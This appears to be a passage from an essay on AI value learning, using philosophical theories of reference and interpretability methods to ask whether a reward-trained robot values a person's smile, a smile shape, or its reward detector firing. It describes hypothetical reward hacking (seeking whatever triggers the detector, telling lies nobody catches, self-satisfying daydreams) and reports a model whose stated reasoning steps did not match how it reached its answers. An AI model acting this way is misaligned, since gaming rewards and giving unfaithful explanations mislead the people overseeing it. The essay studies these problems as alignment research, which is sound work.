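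For example, suppose that the activation of the robot's "smile" variable is the share of four associations that are present: an upturned mouth, a living face, pleasure, and a person in the room. Years later, Alice starts working from home and appears on a screen in the kitchen as a cartoon that smiles whenever she is pleased. When the cartoon smiles, two of the four associations are present (an upturned mouth and pleasure), so the activation is 0.5. With a weight of 1, the score is also 0.5.

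The weights determined this score before anyone had thought of the cartoon. But as the robot learns more about such cartoons, its world-model may come to treat pleasure and an upturned mouth as enough for a smile, which would raise the score to 1. Or it may form a separate concept for cartoon smiles and stop activating the old one. New concepts start with no value, so the score would fall to 0. Neither change involves a reward. A theory based on the robot's fully informed responses would have to account for how the information itself had altered the concept, perhaps differently depending on what the robot learned first.

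Byrnes doesn't know what a real AI would do in such cases. It might form a preference more or less at random, or it might dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones and end up indifferent.

Byrnes suspects that people's apparent advantage in extending a concept like "human flourishing" to new cases is partly an illusion. "Human flourishing" is to a large extent another word for "good", much as "firm" is an approving word for "obstinate". To judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, you think about it from several angles and notice how you react, which is why the concept seems to extend so well. An AI could learn which things people associate with flourishing and still lack those reactions, unless its designers had given it something like human social instincts. Without them, Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that we would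 find blatant.

A commenter on the post was not convinced, pointing out that language models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Their moral intuitions seem to come from similar cases in their training text, from what people have written about morality, and from later training on feedback from an AI guided by a written constitution. The commenter also thinks human morality depends more on culture and argument than Byrnes allows. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, and hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the intuitions of a modern utilitarian.

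Byrnes replied that he might have been missing something and had perhaps been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human writing. He still worries about later systems because he expects them to depend less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning.

They also disagreed about what counts as a new case. Byrnes had argued in the post that a science-fiction scenario is a poor test of a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new case would be as foreign to the model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter replied that people may not pass this test either. Our morals would probably look bad to the Egyptian, since we neglect the worship of Ra. We may think that the Egyptians would agree with us after enough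 reflection, but "of course we would say that in any case". Kripke's sceptic would likewise object that we are judging how the Egyptians' concepts should extend by how ours did.

### Correction by a community

Kripke's response, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is a *sceptical solution*. On this view, no fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition, but other people can still be entitled to say that they did. We say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because anyone who buys five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do. Kripke thinks that if we considered a person entirely alone, we would have no grounds for saying that any of their answers was wrong.

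Boghossian doubts that agreement is the test. If you had reason to think that drink or old age had ruined your arithmetic, you would judge whether Jones could add by whether she got the sums right, not by whether she agreed with you. He also criticises a stronger theory, on which being correct is the same as agreeing with the community. If a cow on a dark night can fool one person, he argues, it can fool "17,000 people just like me", and on this theory they would all be right.

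A continuing supply of rewards can correct a learner's forecasts when they drift, but it cannot take the place of a community, because the detector that supplies the rewards also responds to the plastic mask. If the detector sets the standard, the robot was right to approach the mask and wrong to lose interest in it. Further training would reinforce this, because a mask that the robot had touched would bring a reward it had not forecast, and "mask" might get some of the credit. More detectors of the same kind would make the same error.

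The sceptic can also ask whether the detector detects smiles and sometimes goes wrong, or detects smile shapes and always gets them right. The designers can say that it is for detecting smiles, but then the standard comes from them and not from the reward.

People in a community can also correct those who correct them. A pupil can point out a teacher's mistake in addition, and the teacher can check. The robot has no way to correct its detector's mistake about the plastic mask. Designers would come much closer to a practice of correction if they examined disputed cases, repaired the detector and withdrew mistaken rewards. They would have to keep doing this for as long as they wanted to hold the robot to a standard.

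The article *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes replacing the idea of correct use with agreement between people's dispositions or, for someone who lives alone, with the stability of that person's dispositions. The robot's designers could then stop asking whether approaching the mask was a mistake and ask how far the robot's scores agree with Alice's preferences, which they can at least measure. But they could no longer say that the robot and Alice were both wrong about something.

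### Testing language models for quus

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher use Kripke's puzzle to criticise how researchers test language models. A community can keep correcting a speaker, but a benchmark is a fixed list of judgements about fixed cases. Even when the cases are unusual, a good score adds only a finite number to those the model already fits. Barman, Naim and Asher therefore test whether a model applies a rule reliably as the cases get larger.

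For addition, they trained six models on 50,000 sums each, with a limit on the number of digits. They tested each model on 2,000 sums within the limit, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits over it, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits over it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In some versions they also gave the model help, such as a richer representation of each number or markers showing which digits belonged in the same column.

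| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Within the limit | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, richer numbers | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

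Lucie-7B's answers look a little like quus, with the break at 30 digits. Barman and colleagues take the sudden drop as a sign that the models haven't learned the rule, because they would expect limits of memory or precision to cause a gentler decline. But adding longer numbers also requires a model to represent longer numerals, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate failure to do that from failure to learn the rule. The column markers helped a great deal even though they contain no instructions for carrying, so at least part of the trouble was lining up the digits. As with the person who forgets to carry, we could describe Lucie-7B as meaning addition and making mistakes, or as computing some other function correctly.

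They also tested the word "all", which should work the same way for a list of any length. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one version, they told it to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They then trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on sequences of up to 100. Networks that also learned to write out each step stayed accurate on longer sequences than those that learned only the answers, but they eventually failed too.

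These models are small or medium-sized and worked without a calculator, and the Qwen models had their extended reasoning switched off. The results therefore don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. No score could satisfy Kripke's sceptic anyway, because a model that added perfectly up to a million digits would still fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for longer numbers.

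Another of the experiments is more useful for finding out what a robot values. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to record every step, with 100 problems at each length. Qwen3-32B got 90 of the five-digit sums right, but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560 it wrote down a 0 at every step, which would have led to 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Its answers were largely independent of the steps it had written. Likewise, a robot could make the choices its designers wanted and explain them by mentioning Alice's pleasure, even though something else had produced the scores.

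## Philosophical accounts of what fixes reference, applied to rewards

If a robot's explanations can be independent of what produced its scores, the designers can't find out what it values by asking it. Its scores alone also don't determine whether it values people's smiles or smile shapes. Philosophers have looked for an answer in other facts, such as which properties the world contains, what an inner state was selected for, what causes that state, and which beliefs and desires would make sense of the agent's behaviour.

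Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that many philosophical theories of what fixes reference rely on one of two principles. Under an *information* principle, a state represents what its activity correlates with, so a neuron that fires in response to edges represents edges. Under a *use* principle, a state represents what it directs behaviour towards. If amplifying a variable makes a system seek out cats, that is evidence that the variable represents cats.

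For Alice's robot, the two principles apply to different parts of the causal chain. The version from the last section has no concept of its detector and gives all its value to the variable its designers label "smile". When Alice smiles, the camera forms an image, and the chain then splits into one branch that runs through the detector to the reward and another that runs through the smile variable to the robot's plans. So the detector and the variable have a common cause, but neither causes the other.

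Suppose the variable was active 1,000 times during training.

| What happened | Times | Person smiling | Smile shape in the image | Detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice smiled and the detector fired | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice smiled but a fault in the detector missed it | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The camera saw a plastic mask or a cereal box | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

A person was smiling 99 percent of the time, the detector fired 99.5 percent of the time, and there was always a smile shape in the image.

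### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis held that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. He used this idea in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) against Hilary Putnam, who had argued that a theory as well verified as possible could not turn out to be false.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, describes the resulting theory as a balance between two aims. The right interpretation of a language should make the sentences its speakers accept come out true, and it should assign their words objectively natural referents. On the usual reading, which Weatherson states in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it, though Schwarz thinks this misreads Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement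 to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that Lewis meant the preference for natural properties to apply to thoughts as well as words, so we can try it on the robot.

Lewis held that the fundamental properties of physics are perfectly natural, and that any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of them. "Smile" needs a very long definition, but "smile before 2030 or frown afterwards" needs a longer one. The same measure counts against interpretations that replace every object with a stand-in, since they normally need the ordinary definitions plus a rule for swapping the objects.

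Naturalness is much less help in choosing between the smile and the detector. Smiles, masks and cereal boxes all set off the detector, so "whatever sets off the detector" is not very natural. But the firing itself is a voltage in a circuit, and its definition in physical terms may well be shorter than that of a smile, which involves muscles, faces and living things. A smile shape in the image is also fairly simple, and it fits the variable's record perfectly, so on Lewis's account the variable may well refer to the shape. Nobody has written out definitions like these, and it's unclear how much misfit a given gain in naturalness should outweigh.

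Williams (2007) argues in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that the account can also give a definite but absurd answer. Suppose everything we believed about the world consisted of two sentences, "Alice smiles" and "Bob doesn't smile". Let "Alice" refer to the number 0, "Bob" to the number 1, and "smiles" apply only to 0. Both sentences are then true. Leon Henkin proved that any consistent theory in standard logic has an interpretation that makes it true, and we can often build one out of numbers.

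The number interpretation doesn't start from the ordinary one, so it need not be longer. If our beliefs allow for a world with finitely many things, we could write out the number interpretation as a set of lists. Suppose these lists contain *m* logical connectives. The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how much structure lies between smiles and fundamental physics. Williams imagines worlds that match ours down to the quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of still smaller ones. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "smile" but not the lists. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation needs more than *m* connectives. People in that world would behave just as we do, but on Lewis's account their names for each other would not refer to people, because the number interpretation would be better. Williams adds that we have no grounds for confidence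 that our world isn't like this.

Williams targets the version of Lewis's theory in which an interpretation must make true whatever people find too obvious to question. He doesn't claim to have refuted another version, based on the conventions that govern what people say. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that the number interpretation depends on fundamental properties more than Williams assumes. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers another way out, which is to allow large-scale properties to be natural in their own right. Extra layers of physics would then not be a problem. But the robot's designers would still need to know whether smiles are more natural than smile shapes, and it's hard to see how they could find out.

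### The frog and the pellet

*Teleosemantics* explains what a state represents by the state's function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because natural selection favoured them for it. The theory allows for mistakes because a state can fail to match what it has the function of matching, just as a heart can fail to pump.

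The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The target is often a fly, but Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that a pellet from an air gun could produce the same response. The brain state that triggers the tongue could represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The frog is wrong about the pellet on the first two readings and right on the third. Its evolutionary history fits all three, because frogs got food by catching flies, and they caught flies by responding to small, dark, moving things.

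On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which here is the one that catches prey. The state represents whatever had to be there for that system to do its job on the occasions that led to its selection. A frog that caught a pellet got no meal, so the state represents frog food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts critics' objection that this makes the content far too specific. An infected fly was no use to a frog, and neither was a healthy one if a crow was standing nearby, so the theory seems to imply that the state represents uninfected food with no crow around.

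Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things. It can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition, because frogs can't see nutrition. So the state represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. But a frog with a damaged thalamus makes a mistake when it attacks the experimenter's hand.

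Neander also has to explain why the state doesn't represent the light on the frog's retina. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing in front of the frog, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that many critics find this unconvincing.

We can apply these theories to the robot by replacing evolution with training and food with reward, since several supporters of teleosemantics allow learning to create functions. On Millikan's theory, the variable represents whatever had to be present for the robot's plans to earn a reward. This was the firing of the detector, which was both necessary and sufficient. A smile was not sufficient, because the detector missed it on five occasions, and it was not necessary, because a mask or a cereal box set off the detector on ten others.

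Neander's theory gives a different result. The detector doesn't cause the variable to become active, so the variable can't have the function of responding to the detector. From across the room, the robot also can't tell a living face from a plastic one. The variable therefore represents a smile-shaped thing in front of the camera, and a mask fits that description as well as Alice does.

Paul Pietroski illustrates the difference with a story. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see red things such as the sunrise. This keeps them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents an absence of snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski thinks that the kimu may know nothing about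 snorf. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go there.

We could run a similar test on the robot by switching off its learning and unplugging its detector. It would go on making coffee for Alice and seeking out her smile, even though its detector would never fire again. Neander's description would therefore predict its behaviour better than Millikan's.

The frog's state is like a perception, but a value is more like a desire. David Papineau's version of teleosemantics starts with desires, and says that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Training strengthened the robot's desire when its plans ended with the detector firing, so this view also implies that the desire is for the detector to fire. But a desire need not be for the effect that led selection to favour it. People may want sex and not babies, even if the desire for sex spread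 because it led to babies.

### What a reward recruits

Fred Dretske's account fits reward learning more directly than either Millikan's or Neander's. He starts with *indication*. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, in the local circumstances,

P(*C* | *R*) = 1

and this isn't just a coincidence. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells. If manufacturers started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

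Dretske appeals to a state's history to explain how it can represent something that isn't so, since a state can indicate only what is so. Roughly, *R* represents *C* if some process recruited *R* to cause a movement because *R* indicated *C*. The process may be learning, and in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he required learning for the kind of content that can explain what an animal does.

This closely resembles what happens when a reward gives weight to a concept. Before training, the smile variable went on and off without affecting anything the robot did. Afterwards it led the robot to make coffee. While the rewards were recruiting it, the variable indicated only the smile shape in the image, so this is what it represents on Dretske's account. It didn't indicate smiles, because indication requires 100 percent reliability and the variable was only 99 percent reliable, and it didn't indicate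 the firing of the detector either. If a shadow had activated the variable even once without forming a smile shape, the variable would have indicated none of the three and, on the strict definition, would now represent none of them. Fodor doubted whether real learning often meets such a strict condition. Dretske sometimes wrote of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests a looser standard, but the variable would still represent the shape under that standard.

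The result is different again if we ask which correlation the variable was recruited for. The masks and cereal boxes brought rewards that helped keep the variable's weight up, and the five missed smiles pushed it down. So the rewards recruited the variable for its correlation with the detector. Smile shapes caused all of the detector's firings, whereas someone who thinks the variable refers to smiles can say only that smiles caused nearly all of them.

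If the record had contained no errors, the variable would have indicated the smile, the shape and the firing equally well. Dretske recognised this difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone uses a bar magnet to draw them up to their deaths, it is unclear whether the bacteria have misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly represented the local magnetic field.

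In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. The robot might learn to tell from Alice's laugh that she is smiling when her back is turned. Then no single pattern in the image would accompany the variable, and the smile itself would be the best candidate for what the variable represents. Barry Loewer objected that a creature has learned only a finite list of cues by the time it dies, so its state could represent that list instead.

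A further problem for the robot is that learning from reward favours its variable only to the extent that the variable correlates with the detector's output. The variable becomes connected to smiles as the robot learns to predict its sensory input, but every smile that the camera misses still lowers the value the robot places on the variable.

Bergman's version of Dretske's argument uses a frog's learning to help settle what its internal state represents. Bergman imagines a frog that hates swallowing pellets and learns not to snap at anything that follows the pop of an air gun. If its state represented small, dark, moving things, learning would be making the frog worse at recognising them. It seems more sensible to say that the state represented flies, or something edible, all along, and that the frog has got better at recognising them.

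The argument works because swallowing a pellet feels different to the frog from swallowing a fly. The robot has no comparable way to tell a mask from a smile, because its detector rewards both equally. It would lose reward by learning to ignore masks and gain reward by learning to seek out whatever sets off the detector. The argument that supports flies as the referent for the frog therefore supports whatever sets off the detector as the referent for the robot.

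### Which property explains the others

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that the frog raises two separate problems. The first is which link in the causal chain a state represents, such as the fly or the light on the retina. The second is which property it represents at that link, since the same object is a fly, is food, and is small and dark.

To decide what a state represents, Artiga follows Millikan in looking at the system that uses the state. For example, dragonflies have a set of neurons that guide them to their prey with about 95 percent success. The simplest explanation of how the system that uses this state succeeded in the past doesn't need to mention the light on the eye, because light doesn't feed a dragonfly, but it may have to mention several properties of the prey. Artiga's rule is that the state represents the subset of these properties that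 best explains why they all occur together.

Suppose that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, and that *P* contains being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and being able to fly. Artiga suggests counting how many of the other properties each one explains. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, nutritious and able to fly. Being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it can fly. So on this account, the neurons represent mosquitoes.

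We can do the same for the robot, treating the links in its causal chain as the members of *P*.

| Member of *P* | Others it helps to explain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is pleased | The smile, the image, the firing | 3 |
| Alice smiles | The image, the firing | 2 |
| The image contains a smile shape | The firing | 1 |
| The detector fires | None | 0 |

Alice's pleasure, which the designers presumably wanted, comes first and the detector last. But this result depends on what goes into *P*. A complete explanation of the robot's rewards would include Alice, but the simplest one mentions only the detector's firing. If *P* contains only the firing, there is nothing to compare it with, and the variable represents the firing. The dragonfly's case is different because the mosquito itself feeds it.

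The masks and cereal boxes also complicate the result. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and being a mosquito doesn't explain being an aphid. Artiga accepts that the dragonflies' neurons then represent something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper". If masks became a regular source of reward, the robot's variable might similarly represent "a smile or a mask". Artiga also says the rule might need changes before it could cover beliefs and desires.

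Bergman thinks we should stop looking for a single answer in cases like the frog's. The frog's state has the function of matching food and also of matching small, dark, moving things, so he suggests that it has both contents. The first helps to explain why snapping is useful, and the second reflects what the frog can tell apart. He thinks human beliefs escape this indeterminacy because people reach the same belief from many kinds of evidence and use it in many ways, and only the belief's truth helps all those uses succeed. The robot's variable might also escape it as the robot learned more, but Bergman doesn't discuss states that resemble desires.

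### Misfires

Jerry Fodor wanted a theory that didn't rely on a state's history of selection. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, makes mistakes impossible, as we saw in the example of the horsey-looking cow. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor proposed that a concept refers to *X*s if *X*s cause it as a matter of law and anything else that causes it does so only because *X*s do.

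For example, a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street can make someone think of a cat. It does this only because cats make people think of cats. If cats stopped having that effect, the paper would too, but cats would still have it even if paper never did again. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and it lets us classify the thought caused by the paper as an error.

The activations caused by masks seem to be misfires in the same way. With a sharper camera, smiles would still activate the robot's variable but masks would not, so the variable would refer to smiles. The detector isn't a candidate referent, since it doesn't activate the variable.

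But we also have to check what would happen if smiles stopped activating the variable. Engineers could remove whatever responds to an upturned curve, in which case masks would stop activating the variable too. Or they could make the variable ignore anything with the texture of living skin, and masks would still activate it. The theory implies that the variable is about smiles only if we have some reason to consider the first change and not the second. That reason can't be that the variable is about smiles, since the theory is supposed to establish this.

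The image raises a similar difficulty. Smiles activate the variable through the image, so if the image stopped activating it, smiles would stop activating it too. But if an engineer fed the same image directly into the robot, the variable would become active with nobody smiling. The effect of smiles on the variable therefore depends on the effect of the image, but not the reverse, which suggests that the variable refers to a pattern of pixels. This is less of a problem if the robot can also recognise a smile by hearing a laugh, because smiles can then activate the variable without the image.

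The theory may also depend on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver and thinker, which presumably means one whose parts are working properly. If a part works properly when it does what it was selected for, the theory relies on functions. The robot's designers can check their plans to see whether its camera is intact, but they have no plans for a variable that the robot learned by itself.

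### The most reasonable interpretation

Donald Davidson and David Lewis began with the whole agent. In 1973 Davidson described *radical interpretation*, the project of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. In his reply the next year, Lewis imagined doing this for a man named Karl, about whom we know every physical fact. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis also allowed facts about what goes on inside the agent. Both wanted the assignment of beliefs and desires that makes the agent most reasonable. As Chalmers puts the basic principle, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

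Consider again the robot that goes up to a plastic mask, touches it and loses interest.

| What the robot might want | Going to the mask | Leaving it after touching it |
|---|---|---|
| People to smile | Reasonable if it thinks the mask is a person | Reasonable |
| Smile shapes | Reasonable | Odd, since the shape is still there |
| The detector to fire | Odd, since it has no concept of the detector | Odd, since the mask still sets the detector off |

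The first row makes the most sense of the robot, so it wants people to smile, and going up to the mask was the mistake. Its dispositions alone couldn't determine this. A robot that stayed with the mask would probably want smile shapes, and one that understood its detector and kept holding drawings up to its camera would probably want the detector to fire. All three robots could have had the same rewards.

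But an interpreter can often attribute a different desire and adjust the attributed beliefs to compensate. A robot that wants smile shapes would also leave the mask if it believed that hard, cold things can't have them. We normally wouldn't attribute such a strange belief to a person, but it is harder to know what is strange for a robot that learned everything from a camera in one kitchen. Davidson accepted that several interpretations can do equally well, but denied that this makes a person's states of mind "somehow vague or unreal" (quoted by Bergman). Lewis used natural properties to choose between interpretations, which brings back the problem of whether a smile is more natural than a smile shape.

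A learner may also not be reasonable enough to interpret this way. In the CoinRun experiments, one part of the agent valued the end wall while another ran straight through it, and no single goal explains both.

### Interpreting an AI system

Lewis said that his project of interpreting Karl wasn't a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a brain. Researchers have all or nearly all of that information for an AI system. Chalmers proposes that they work out a system's goals and beliefs from its structure, weights, activity and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. He calls the ideal result a *thought log*, a running record of these attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He uses "goal" in a broad sense that applies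 even to a thermostat, to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds.

A list of active concepts isn't enough for such a log, because "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In the toy robot, this part is easy, because anything that gets positive weight in the value function counts as something the robot wants. It is harder to write down what that thing is.

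One method is to train a *probe*, a simple program that reads some fact off a network's internal activity. Researchers trained a probe on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, and it detected whether there was a black tile on a certain square. When they changed the activity to match a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. So the activity carried information about the board, and the network used it.

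Researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe, and those are easy to get for a game board. A probe trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people could read smiles off the robot's activity very accurately, but a probe for smile shapes would do just as well on the same photographs. Adding pictures of masks would distinguish the two probes, but if the variable responded to masks, the researchers would still have to decide whether that response was an error. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

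With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. It is a second network that re-describes a model's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied one with 34 million features to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Judged by either information or use, the feature seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too. We could say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfires, or that it represents a broader class of bridges, much as we could say that the frog is wrong about the pellet or right about a small, dark, moving thing.

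Even a perfect reading of the network might not settle what a state represents, because on the most popular theories that depends partly on the system's surroundings. Suppose a second robot ends up with exactly the same weights after training in a shop full of smiling mannequins. If content depends on history, the variable might represent people's smiles in one robot and mannequins' smiles in the other. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could sometimes make do with a description that ignores the difference. For the two robots, this might be "the upturned shape on the faces around here". That would be enough to predict what either robot will do, but not to determine whether a smiling mannequin meets its goal.

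### Definite answers the designers didn't want

These accounts give the following answers for the robot that values its smile variable, has no concept of its detector and leaves the mask after touching it.

| Account | What the variable refers to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (Lewis) | Probably the smile shape in the image | The simplest interpretation may be absurd |
| Function, judged by use (Millikan, Papineau) | The detector's firing | The robot would seek smiles without it |
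| Function, judged by response (Neander) | A smile-shaped thing in front of the camera | It may not exclude the image |
| Recruitment by learning (Dretske) | The smile shape in the image | One stray activation can leave no answer |
| The most explanatory property (Artiga) | Alice's pleasure, or the detector's firing | It depends on which facts explain the reward |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Smiles, or the image | It depends on which changes we consider |
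| The most reasonable interpretation (Davidson, Lewis) | People's smiles | Different beliefs can support different desires |

Only one version of one account gives the answer the designers presumably wanted, that the robot values Alice's pleasure. Some of the other answers are also definite. On Dretske's account, the robot values a smile shape in the image, which gives it no reason to care whether Alice is pleased, or even whether she is there. Refuting every argument for indeterminacy would therefore show that the robot values something in particular, but not that it values what the designers wanted.

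The accounts also differ in what the designers could do about it. If function fixes reference, they could build a detector that responds more reliably to Alice's pleasure, since the variable would then have its weight because of her pleasure. If the most reasonable interpretation fixes reference, a better detector would help only if it changed what the robot did, for instance by making it reject a plan that would leave Alice smiling but miserable. If reference depends on which properties are natural, the designers could only train the robot to use a different variable, because they cannot make pleasure a more natural property than a smile by changing the robot.

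## Signals other than reward that could single out a concept

Alice's designers have so far taught the robot only through a reward that depends on events outside it. They could also make the reward depend on what the robot is thinking, write a value into the robot by hand, let it ask what they meant, or give it instructions while it trains. Each method supplies information that a list of smiles and rewards lacks, but it does so through a new signal that the robot or its designers must interpret.

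### Rewards for thoughts

Byrnes believes that people care about each other partly because some of their rewards depend on their thoughts. Hard-wired circuits have no direct access to learned concepts, such as the idea of a friend in trouble on another continent. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sets out his hypothesis about how the brain connects these circuits to such concepts.

On this account, circuits in the brainstem respond to crude cues such as faces, voices and the way people move by switching on an internal flag that means roughly "I am thinking of someone". A predictor learns to forecast the flag from the concepts active at the time, so it effectively learns to recognise people. Its forecast can also activate the flag, so merely thinking of a person can switch it on. Other circuits respond to the flag by issuing rewards.

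The recogniser learns only while a hard-wired cue is present. We can express this by adding a switch to the update rule from the cake example. Let *h* be 1 if a cue is present and 0 if not, let *q* be the recogniser's forecast, and let the weight of each concept change by

Δ*u*ᵢ = η*g*(*h* − *q*)*c*ᵢ

where the switch *g* is 1 when a cue is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that "my friend" has a weight of 1 and η is 0.1. Without the switch, every thought of the absent friend would count as a false alarm and take a tenth off the weight, which would fall to 0.12 after 20 thoughts. With the switch, it stays at 1.

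The flag also helps the brain register how the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any feeling that becomes active in the cortex is one it associates with the other person. A predictor that learned from the brain's own feelings can then detect this feeling. A friend's apparent pleasure brings a reward, as does an enemy's apparent pain.

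In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button. He would press it on the first day, when it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect us and spare 100,000 people from HIV. The offers get worse every day, and by the tenth the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer, even though nobody would ever find out if he accepted.

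Byrnes expects an AI rewarded only for outward events to learn to accept such offers, just as it would learn to tell lies that nobody catches. He himself finds the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant. He has never seen one, and a faceless alien that spoke by gurgling might not trigger any of his hard-wired cues. But his recogniser can respond to the idea of someone suffering, and having that idea while alone doesn't untrain the recogniser. *Reward Function Design* gives a more everyday example. If seeing a spider were the only unpleasant part, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

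There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Byrnes is very confident about the hard-wired cues and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure about the circuit for compassion, which he calls oversimplified at best. He cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they felt friendly towards it, but he points out that they may just have found a happy squeak rewarding. Nobody has located the flag, and he proposes looking for it by finding the cells that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and studying each destination. In the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he still describes the hypothesis as a sketch.

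Suppose the designers gave Alice's robot a recogniser of pleased people and rewarded the robot whenever the recogniser responded. If Alice laughed with her back to the camera, the robot would think of her as pleased and receive a reward, although the old detector would have found no smile. If the robot knew a smile was forced, it would receive no reward. These rewards could favour Alice's pleasure over the image of her smile, and rewards from the old detector could not.

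Rewards that depend on thoughts would also fit a new rival, "I think that Alice is pleased". A robot with that value could satisfy it by daydreaming. Byrnes suspects that people do something similar when they imagine how they look to others, and he wouldn't be surprised if some did it 10,000 times a day for the small reward it brings. He thinks that making rewards depend on thoughts is necessary for safety but not enough. Curiosity also depends on thoughts, but he expects it to make matters worse.

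The recogniser's own concept of a person is also open to question, because it learns from cues that a mask or a photograph can trigger. Taken literally, the rule above never gives it a negative case, since the right answer is "person" whenever it learns. If "kitchen" were active every time, it would gain weight alongside "person" and never lose it. Byrnes's answer to this kind of problem is that noticing a person draws attention away from other thoughts, so the active concepts are mostly about the person. That may rule out "kitchen", but not "face" or "animal", which are also about the person. The breadth of the recogniser's concept is therefore still unsettled, as the robot's was when it had met only Alice.

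### Writing the value in by hand

The designers could bypass rewards by finding the robot's concept of a smile, setting its weight to 1 and all other weights to 0, and switching off further learning of values. Byrnes proposed a plan of this kind for "human flourishing" in 2023, though he thought it more realistic to limit later learning than to stop it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed something similar in 2022. Byrnes expects an AI's beliefs and desires to be in separate structures, so that engineers could edit the desires alone, whereas Wentworth expects a single learned structure that contains both.

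Editing has an advantage over reward because designers can safely use cases in which the detector's response doesn't match whether someone is smiling. With reward, these cases taught the robot the wrong lesson. Designers who are only looking for a variable can check whether it becomes active when Alice laughs behind the camera and stays inactive when the camera sees a mask, without giving a reward that would change what the robot values.

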